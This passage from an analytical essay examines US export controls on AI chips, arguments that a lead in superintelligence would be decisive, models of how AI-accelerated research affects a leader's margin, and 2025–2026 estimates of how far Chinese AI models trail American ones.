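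In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on data exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes a new pair of tests, either of which is enough to restrict a chip. One is the old score of 4,800, now called total processing performance. The other is for less powerful chips that score at least 1,600, and uses performance density:

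performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The limit on density, which is a chip's computing power divided by its area, is 5.92. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that officials wanted to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that had the same total computing power. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have half the computing power (2,496) and half the area, so its density would still be 6.0 and it would still need a licence. Quarters, with a computing power of 1,248 each, would not need one, but a developer would need four times as many chips and would lose time moving data between them.

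A lower band of limits also covers chips with a score of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92, according to Export Compliance Daily. A company that wants to sell such a chip to China must notify the US government, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside this band.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data exchange (GB per second) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
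|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing score, which makes it a poor chip for training. But it reads its memory faster than the H100 does, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can answer users, and neither set of thresholds covered it.

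The 2023 revision also stopped Chinese companies from using their foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, because the licence requirement now depended on where a company had its headquarters. Sales to a number of other countries needed licences too, though officials would normally approve them. Officials wanted to see where the chips went, after reports that buyers had used third countries to get around the rules.

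### Memory, and then the rest of the world

*U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) counts four more far-reaching updates to the US controls in the last months of the Biden administration. The first, on 2 December 2024, covered high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to supply it with data quickly. China's own AI chips needed this memory, and South Korean companies made most of it. The Commerce Department restricted any stack that could move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. It also restricted 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers. Chinese companies had still been able to buy the memory for two years after the first controls. The new limit did not cover memory already built into a finished chip, so the H20 stayed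 on sale.

The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Earlier rules had mostly concerned China and countries that might supply it, whereas this one divided the whole world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them.
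- Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, had a limit.

The basic limit for a middle-tier country was a total processing performance of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 each. Small orders didn't count towards this limit, and trusted companies could apply to build more. An American company with general permission to build abroad still had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

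The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, unless the developer had published the weights. A middle-tier country's 50,000 H100s could reach that total in about two months, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The chip limit would not have stopped the country from training one such model, but would have made it hard to keep up as American companies built much larger clusters.

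Sullivan had described the earlier controls as a "small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies (quoted in *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China*, 2023). The Diffusion Rule still covered few technologies, but it limited sales to most countries. Its advocates wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying or renting chips through intermediaries, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Opponents warned that restricted countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

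### Whether the controls can work

The case for controlling chips is that officials can count them and need to regulate only the few companies that can make them, most of which are in friendly countries. A government can estimate a rival's computing power from sales records, factory output and the size of its data centres, but it has no comparable way to count ideas.

Because the thresholds are fixed, the best chips move further above the legal limit as they improve, which closely fits Sullivan's aim. The A100 scored 4,992, barely above the limit of 4,800. The H100 scored more than three times the limit, and Nvidia's B200, which reached customers at the end of 2024, scored about 36,000, or 7.5 times the limit. If China could get only what the rules allowed, the gap between its chips and American ones would grow every time Nvidia released a new one. Allen told The Wire China that the controls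 were meant to limit China's future capacity, not to crush its AI industry immediately, which is why he put "the Future of AI" in his title.

This works only if Chinese companies can't obtain better chips illegally or make their own. Smuggling is an old problem, as the Xeon processors show, and advanced AI chips are easy to hide and worth many thousands of dollars each. Production is concentrated, but finished chips pass through many distributors and data centres in many countries. Smuggled chips may still be less useful than legal ones, because training a frontier model requires thousands of chips in one place, with maintenance and software support.

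Chinese buyers can also stockpile before a rule takes effect. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security responded to complaints that the 2022 rule had come too suddenly by saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese companies buy key equipment and parts. But Chinese companies already expected tighter controls and, according to CSIS, were buying chipmaking equipment far faster than market demand justified. They could also buy AI chips for another year, in the form of the A800 and H800. Stockpiled chips gradually fall behind newer ones, but a stockpiled machine can keep making chips for years.

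The most serious objection is that the controls gave China a stronger reason to become self-sufficient. This was truer of Chinese companies than of their government, which hardly needed another reason. In 2018 the United States had cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American parts. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that this had already persuaded Chinese leaders to treat chips as a matter of national security. An American official said of China's efforts to remove foreign technology from its chip supply, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven." Chinese companies had been less eager. They bought Nvidia's chips because those were better and the companies' software already ran on them. The controls gave these companies a reason to buy Chinese chips and help fix the chips' faults.

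The first prominent sign of progress came in August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate60 Pro, a phone with advanced 5G capability. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes the release as a dramatic return after years of tightening controls. SMIC had made the phone's main processor at 7 nanometres, a much more advanced process than the 14-nanometre production that Washington had tried to stop ten months earlier. SMIC used older lithography machines, which need more steps for each chip and produce more defects. Defects are a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger, so each one is more likely to contain a defect. The phone showed that China could make advanced chips, but it did not show whether China could make enough good AI chips at a reasonable cost.

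The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls have promoted a Chinese industry independent of the West, but accepts that they bought time. A delay of a few years would matter a great deal to someone who expects superintelligence within that time, even if China later became self-sufficient. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to worry about that self-sufficiency, because the United States can't slow China down by withholding chips and equipment that China can make itself.

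## 2024: the argument that superintelligence settles the contest

In 2024 three publications linked the contest with China directly to AGI or superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a series of essays in June. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in October, and a congressional commission called for a national AGI programme in November. All three wanted the United States or its allies to get there first, but they made quite different claims about how long the winner's advantage would last.

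### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than any human. Some would work on weapons, and he thinks they might make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

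The arithmetic roughly works, since a century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year. A two-year lead would therefore be worth 20 years and a three-year lead 30. But a six-month lead would be worth only five years, much less than the coalition had over Iraq. For "mere months" to be decisive, as Aschenbrenner also claims they could be, either the explosion would have to be faster or the first superintelligences would need a way to win without waiting for new weapons. He suggests they could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking. He also thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, a claim discussed in a later section.

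The Gulf War is weaker evidence about whether an advantage would be permanent. The coalition set out to free Kuwait and did so, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

Aschenbrenner comes close to claiming a permanent advantage. He writes that being months behind on AGI could mean being "permanently left behind", and in a footnote he expects only a limited time before somebody has "irreversibly pulled away". One reason is economic growth, which he thinks could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year once robots do the physical work. The leader's economy would then dwarf its rivals' within a decade. If two economies started equal, and one grew by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large after ten years. But this assumes that the slower economy stays at 3 per cent for the whole decade, even though its own superintelligence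 might be only months or a couple of years behind.

The other reason is political. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He models the deal on the agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and American military power would back it. On this view, technology alone does not make a lead last; the loser must also agree to stop competing or be too weak to refuse.

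He uses permanence in another sense when he writes about dictators. Robot police and soldiers would never join a coup or an uprising, so a dictator who controlled them might rule for good. That may be the most plausible permanent outcome in the essay, but it concerns a government's power over its own people. Such a dictatorship could coexist with equally powerful rivals elsewhere.

### Why he thought China could still win

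Aschenbrenner did not think the American lead was safe. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the process generation used for Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that a comparable Nvidia chip gave only two to three times as much performance per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 910B.

He also argued that China could afford inefficient chip factories. He estimated that making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20 per cent of its price, and that chips account for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most about 12 per cent of the total. If it cost three times as much and the seller's profit stayed the same, the data centre would cost less than 25 per cent more. This calculation does not show how many chips China could produce, which he called a critical open question. He also noted that Huawei still relied on foreign high-bandwidth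 memory, which Washington had not yet restricted.

He was more worried about electricity. He expected the largest training clusters to need 100 gigawatts, and noted that over the previous decade China had added generating capacity about equal to the total US capacity.

He thought the main American strength was its algorithms, the methods by which developers train their models, and that this might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he believed that someone could explain the key ideas in a one-hour call, and that American laboratories protected them so poorly that China could steal them. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the United States by being less careful. On his account, the American lead is easy to lose before superintelligence and very hard for anyone else to overcome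 afterwards. That change depends on how quickly AI can improve itself.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about medicine, poverty and other areas in which AI might do good. It describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought it might arrive as early as 2026.

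He wanted a coalition of democracies to get a clear advantage in it by securing their supply chains, building quickly, and denying or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. More and more countries would join, until the remaining adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain than to fight a superior opponent.

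Amodei's claim is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's. He says the initial advantage could be "even just a temporary one" and that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He calls the result he hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and says it would be very difficult to achieve. The advantage would last only if the coalition held together and its adversaries gave in. China could refuse the bargain for fear of being kept behind, as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan. However, Amodei's coalition would try much harder to stay ahead than the United States did in 1946.

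Amodei also rejects the idea that self-improving intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. Experiments take time, some data does not exist yet, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. He compares adding intelligence under such limits to hiring more pilots for an air force that is short of planes, which doesn't help much. He expects a very intelligent system to find ways around many of these limits eventually. One can therefore support his strategy without expecting a sudden change, but the slower the change, the longer the coalition must keep China from catching up.

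The physicist Max Tegmark replied that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and harms American national security, regardless of its ethics. If he is right, the coalition should not seek this advantage even if it could succeed.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, reports each year on what trade with China means for American security. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve, made 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that makes companies fill defence orders before others.

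The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first standard describes AGI, but the second comes close to superintelligence. A programme could meet the first and still be far from the second, so it matters which one Congress would have been funding.

The recommendation contains no claim about how long a lead would last or what the country would do with it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is a reasonable reading of history, but he said only that this can often happen, and a shift in the balance of power is much less than permanent dominance.

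According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. This is a good reason to worry about losing, but it also suggests that the winner's margin will be small. A journalist in The Obsolete Newsletter complained that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". But Axios (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much.

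### How AI could speed up AI research

A small margin could still be decisive if AI research sped up enough. I. J. Good thought that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows what else must be true for that to happen.

They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026 the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. The total feedback is

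direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

Each effect is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as the easy improvements run out.

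In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.5, and the effect of capability on research is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, researchers make improvements about 1.7 times as fast (2⁰·⁸). Since this is less than double, the percentage growth rate falls. If AI then becomes twice as useful to research, the total rises to 0.4 + (0.5 × 1.6) = 1.2. Doubling efficiency now makes improvements come about 2.3 times as fast, so progress accelerates by itself.

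In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers. AI has to make up the difference, and even an AI that could do all of a researcher's work might not, contrary to what Good assumed.

### A six-month lead, worked through

Automation can matter in a race even without self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that AI takes over most AI research in the leading country six months before it does in the rival country, and that each country's research becomes ten times faster when this happens. An "ordinary month" is the progress human researchers would make in a month at the old speed.

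| Months since the leader passed the threshold | Leader's progress (ordinary months past the threshold) | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

When the rival reaches the threshold, the leader has made 60 ordinary months of progress since passing it. The leader's calendar lead is still six months, because the rival now also moves ten times faster and can make the same progress in six months. The gap then stays at 60 ordinary months, and would grow only if research kept getting faster.

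If algorithms improved at the GPT-2 rate throughout, a rival six ordinary months behind would need about 1.6 times as much computing power as the leader for the same result. A rival 60 ordinary months behind would need about 108 times as much. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the same tenfold speed-up as an example of dangerous progress without an explosion, since the world would get a decade of AI progress every year. Ord adds that widening the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

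But the larger gap doesn't give the leader any more time. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of perhaps two years so that it can use some of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion. In this example, a six-month pause would use up the whole lead, because the rival would close the gap of 60 ordinary months by the end of it.

The result changes a great deal if improvements become harder to find. Suppose the tenfold speed lasts for only 30 ordinary months of progress, after which research returns to its old pace. The leader makes that progress in three months, which widens the gap to 33 ordinary months. The gap stays there until the rival passes the threshold in month 6 and begins its own fast period, which brings the gap back to six ordinary months by month 9. If progress instead stops altogether after 30 ordinary months,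 the rival catches up completely by month 9. In both cases the leader has a large advantage for only a few months and would have to use it in that time.

Limited compute reduces how much AI can speed up research. Suppose researchers spend half the time an improvement takes waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes only the other half ten times faster. An improvement that used to take one month then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 months, so research is only 1.8 times faster. In six months, the leader makes about 11 months of progress at the old pace, and it would make no more than 12 even if its AI researchers worked infinitely fast.

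However, a shortage of compute could also make the lead grow. Suppose the rival passes the threshold with half as much compute as the leader, so its experiments take twice as long. Each improvement then takes the rival 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 months. The leader gains about ten ordinary months of progress on the rival every year, and the calendar lead grows as well. This is probably the best argument for export controls in a race to superintelligence, because it doesn't depend on a sudden explosion. But it does require keeping the rival short of chips year after year, and the rival would be using its own AI to design better ones.

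Theft narrows the gap. If the rival steals the leader's model in month 3 and has it running by month 5, it jumps to 30 ordinary months past the threshold. The leader has reached 50 by then, so the gap is 20 ordinary months instead of 60, and the calendar lead has shrunk to two months. The rival also skips the rest of the work it would have done at human speed. It still needs enough compute to run many copies of the stolen model, so theft helps a country much less if its chips are few or slow. Distillation would help the rival in the same way, but less.

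### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the feedback is today. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent per point, compared with about four times at 15 per cent.

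By this estimate, AI was speeding up its own development in 2026 but could not keep the acceleration going without more people or more compute. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, and the paper finds that the return on each point has been rising. Faster engineering is also an imperfect measure of faster research, since an engineer who writes code in half the time may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

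Better evidence would have to come from the AI companies. According to METR, the companies released a lot of useful data in the first half of 2026, some of it in the documentation for the models Mythos and GPT-5.6. Cunningham and colleagues still don't know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending between people, data and compute, or what share of technical advances AI produces. A government trying to judge how close its rival is to an intelligence explosion presumably knows even less.

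They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient without becoming equally good at anything else. A leader might then be 60 months ahead in algorithms but have a much smaller lead in weapons design or factory management.

Ord gives a more basic reason not to rely on such estimates. Whether progress runs away depends on how capability will affect further improvement from here on, and researchers can measure only how it has done so up to now. The effect could weaken or strengthen later, so a figure above 15 per cent would not prove that an explosion had begun, and 9 per cent does not rule one out.

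His own argument is about the time from one improved system to the next, which he calls the generation time. Mathematical models often let capability approach infinity by a particular date. He proves that this can't happen unless the generation time falls towards zero fast enough, however large each improvement is. It does fall that fast if the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because infinitely many redesigns then fit into two years. But if no redesign can take less than a month, because training and testing a new model takes that long, then each one from the fifth onwards takes a month, and only a finite number fit into two years.

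Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, but they affect only a small part of what makes a system capable. Designing a better training run takes months, and developing a new generation of lithography machines can take decades. He thinks AI progress could plausibly accelerate as machines took over the research, settle at a high but steady rate, and finally level off near some ceiling.

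The leader's advantage would grow during the acceleration, hold roughly steady while both countries improved at the same high rate, and shrink once the leader approached the ceiling. Unless the leader acted against its rival, the advantage could become permanent only if the rival's ceiling were lower. That is possible, because Ord expects some explosions to stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself, for reasons such as the type of hardware, the training data or the AI that started the process. A rival that had learned the leader's methods but could not make or buy the leader's chips would level off lower and stay there until it could get them.

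## January 2025 onward: how long a lead in models has lasted

The worked example assumed a six-month lead. Since January 2025, several organisations have tried to measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Most of their estimates fall between three and nine months, though some people looking at much the same models have concluded that hardly any gap is left.

### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such models in September 2024 and a stronger one, o1, on 17 December. Abiri (2025) says in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that R1 performed comparably to o1, which is roughly right. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, R1 scores 139 points, and o1 scores about 143 in a slightly later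 edition.

Anyone could download R1's weights, and DeepSeek appeared to have trained it for $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors. The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. The full cost of development was probably much higher, as Abiri accepts.

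Computing power is a fairer comparison than price. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month after R1. It took about eight times as many operations to train as R1 and scored only two points higher. R1's training was efficient, even if $6 million understates what it cost.

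DeepSeek's R1 changed minds mainly because it came so soon after OpenAI's o1. No Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, but R1 followed o1 by five weeks. US technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value because of a company that hardly anyone had heard of, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the American lead was probably about three months, not the often-cited 18, as reported in HS Today's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

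Some of the conclusions went too far. R1 did not prove that export controls were useless, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and the Select Committee alleged that DeepSeek also used tens of thousands of restricted chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also says that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, whereas two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

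### Measuring the gap in months

To build its index, Epoch assumes that each model has a single underlying ability and that each test has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. It then estimates the values that best fit all the known results. This lets Epoch put models on one scale even if they were given different tests.

To convert the scores into a lag, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. It counts scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and late 2025, the lag averaged seven months and stayed between four and 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that period was American.

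Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch found that open-weight models were about three months behind on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026.

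The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag becomes six months. The average difference in scores suggests a lag of about seven months, because it was eight points and Epoch AI says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

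A general index can hide large differences between skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability separately because defenders with access to the best closed models need to know how long they have before anyone can download a similar model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put open-weight models' lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

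The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack without help. One requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

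Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in CAISI's private tests V4 Pro performed closer to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. CAISI's judgment calls for some caution because it is part of a government competing with China, although private tests are harder to prepare for than public ones.

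### Percentages, and why the answers differ

By contrast, the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index put Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The 2025 edition had put the American lead at 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If the two editions measured the same thing, the gap grew slightly between February 2025 and March 2026.

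The earlier figures came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players, and a percentage difference between such ratings means very little. With ratings of 1,500 and 1,460, for example, the leader is 2.7 per cent ahead and would win about 56 per cent of votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing the share of votes the leader would win.

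Percentages on ordinary tests also mislead, because no model can score above 100 and the leader's margin has to shrink as the models approach that limit. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, found that Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind US ones on a test called LiveBench, down from 9 per cent in May, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model therefore missed 18.9 points, 14 per cent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's missed.

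The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and how it compares with American models depends on the test. It beat the best American models at designing web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it "reset the AI race overnight". But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest American models at hacking. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated its lag in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

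| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, against the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, using fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Epoch index, against the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch index, using fitted trends | 6.1 |
| Time from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview until a Chinese model matches it, if trends continue | 11 |

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gives 58 per cent of the weight in its index to short coding problems and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Chinese models do well at both. Epoch's index also includes hard mathematics, on which Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old American model. If the trends on each index continue, Chinese models will take the lead on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027 but will never catch up on Epoch's.

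The first four rows of the table show how long ago the United States had what China has now. The last row instead estimates how long China will need to reach what the United States has now. The two lags are equal only if China takes as long to get from its current level to the current US level as the United States did. The forward-looking estimate is more relevant to a leader deciding whether it has time to act, but it is much less certain. Its range is about nine to 14 months, and the analyst had to estimate Mythos Preview's score because Epoch had not published one.

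A later result suggests that 11 months may be too long, at least for hacking. AISI warned in July that its estimate of four to seven months might not apply to the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. But in September, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview could. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this as proof that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The difference between five months and six is small, and matters less than the fact that a large jump did not give the leader much extra time.

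By late November the general gap looked wider again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, although it had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate that the gap could reach nine months if Chinese companies find it harder to copy American models.

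### Published research and cheaper training

A follower can read about a method that took the leader years of failed experiments to find, and it knows from the leader's success that the method is worth pursuing. Abiri notes that developers released 65.7 per cent of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44.4 per cent in 2022, though this count includes many models well below the frontier.

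The leading American companies already keep their best models closed. If American companies also published less research, Chinese researchers would still have their own work to draw on. In 2024 they wrote 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers, compared with 46 from the United States, according to Business Today. American companies also can't hide what a released model can do, and after September 2024 it was public knowledge that reasoning models worked.

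Training also gets cheaper. Reaching the level of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, according to Abiri. A follower that waited two years could get the same result for about a tenth of the money. But the leader can use the cheaper methods too, and spend what it saves on a better model. Falling costs mean that others will eventually reach any given level, but they do little to close the gap at the frontier.

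Better algorithms alone would close the gap slowly. Abiri puts American AI computing capacity at about ten times China's. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, as they did between GPT-2 and 2026, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about two and a half years to match the leader's current models. The measured lag is much shorter, partly because Chinese companies keep adding chips and American companies don't put all their extra computing power into training one model. The other channels probably account for some of the difference too. No government can stop better algorithms from reducing the computing power that training requires, but it can limit how many chips a rival has.

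### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a company sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which are more useful if they include the stronger model's reasoning. The company can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work. Distillation is a normal way to make small, cheap models, but using it to replicate a leading model without permission breaks American AI companies' terms of use (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*).

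In November 2026, two House committees published a joint report on Chinese models, written by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the report's 12 recommendations, which include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. The chairmen argue that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers, and write that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap." They also say that American companies help by selling training data to Chinese developers.

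There is good evidence that distillation happens, but weaker evidence that it explains much of the Chinese laboratories' progress. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, but these companies only use Chinese models and would not know how the developers trained them. The claim therefore depends on the federal investigations and on what American AI companies told the committees. scaling01 writes that Anthropic has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. Some of the laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

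Chinese models have been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025. This could be because of large-scale distillation, because catching up is easier than finding something new, or because Chinese companies train specifically for popular tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also gives distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at building exploits. If American models often refuse such requests, a model trained on their answers would have few good examples to learn from.

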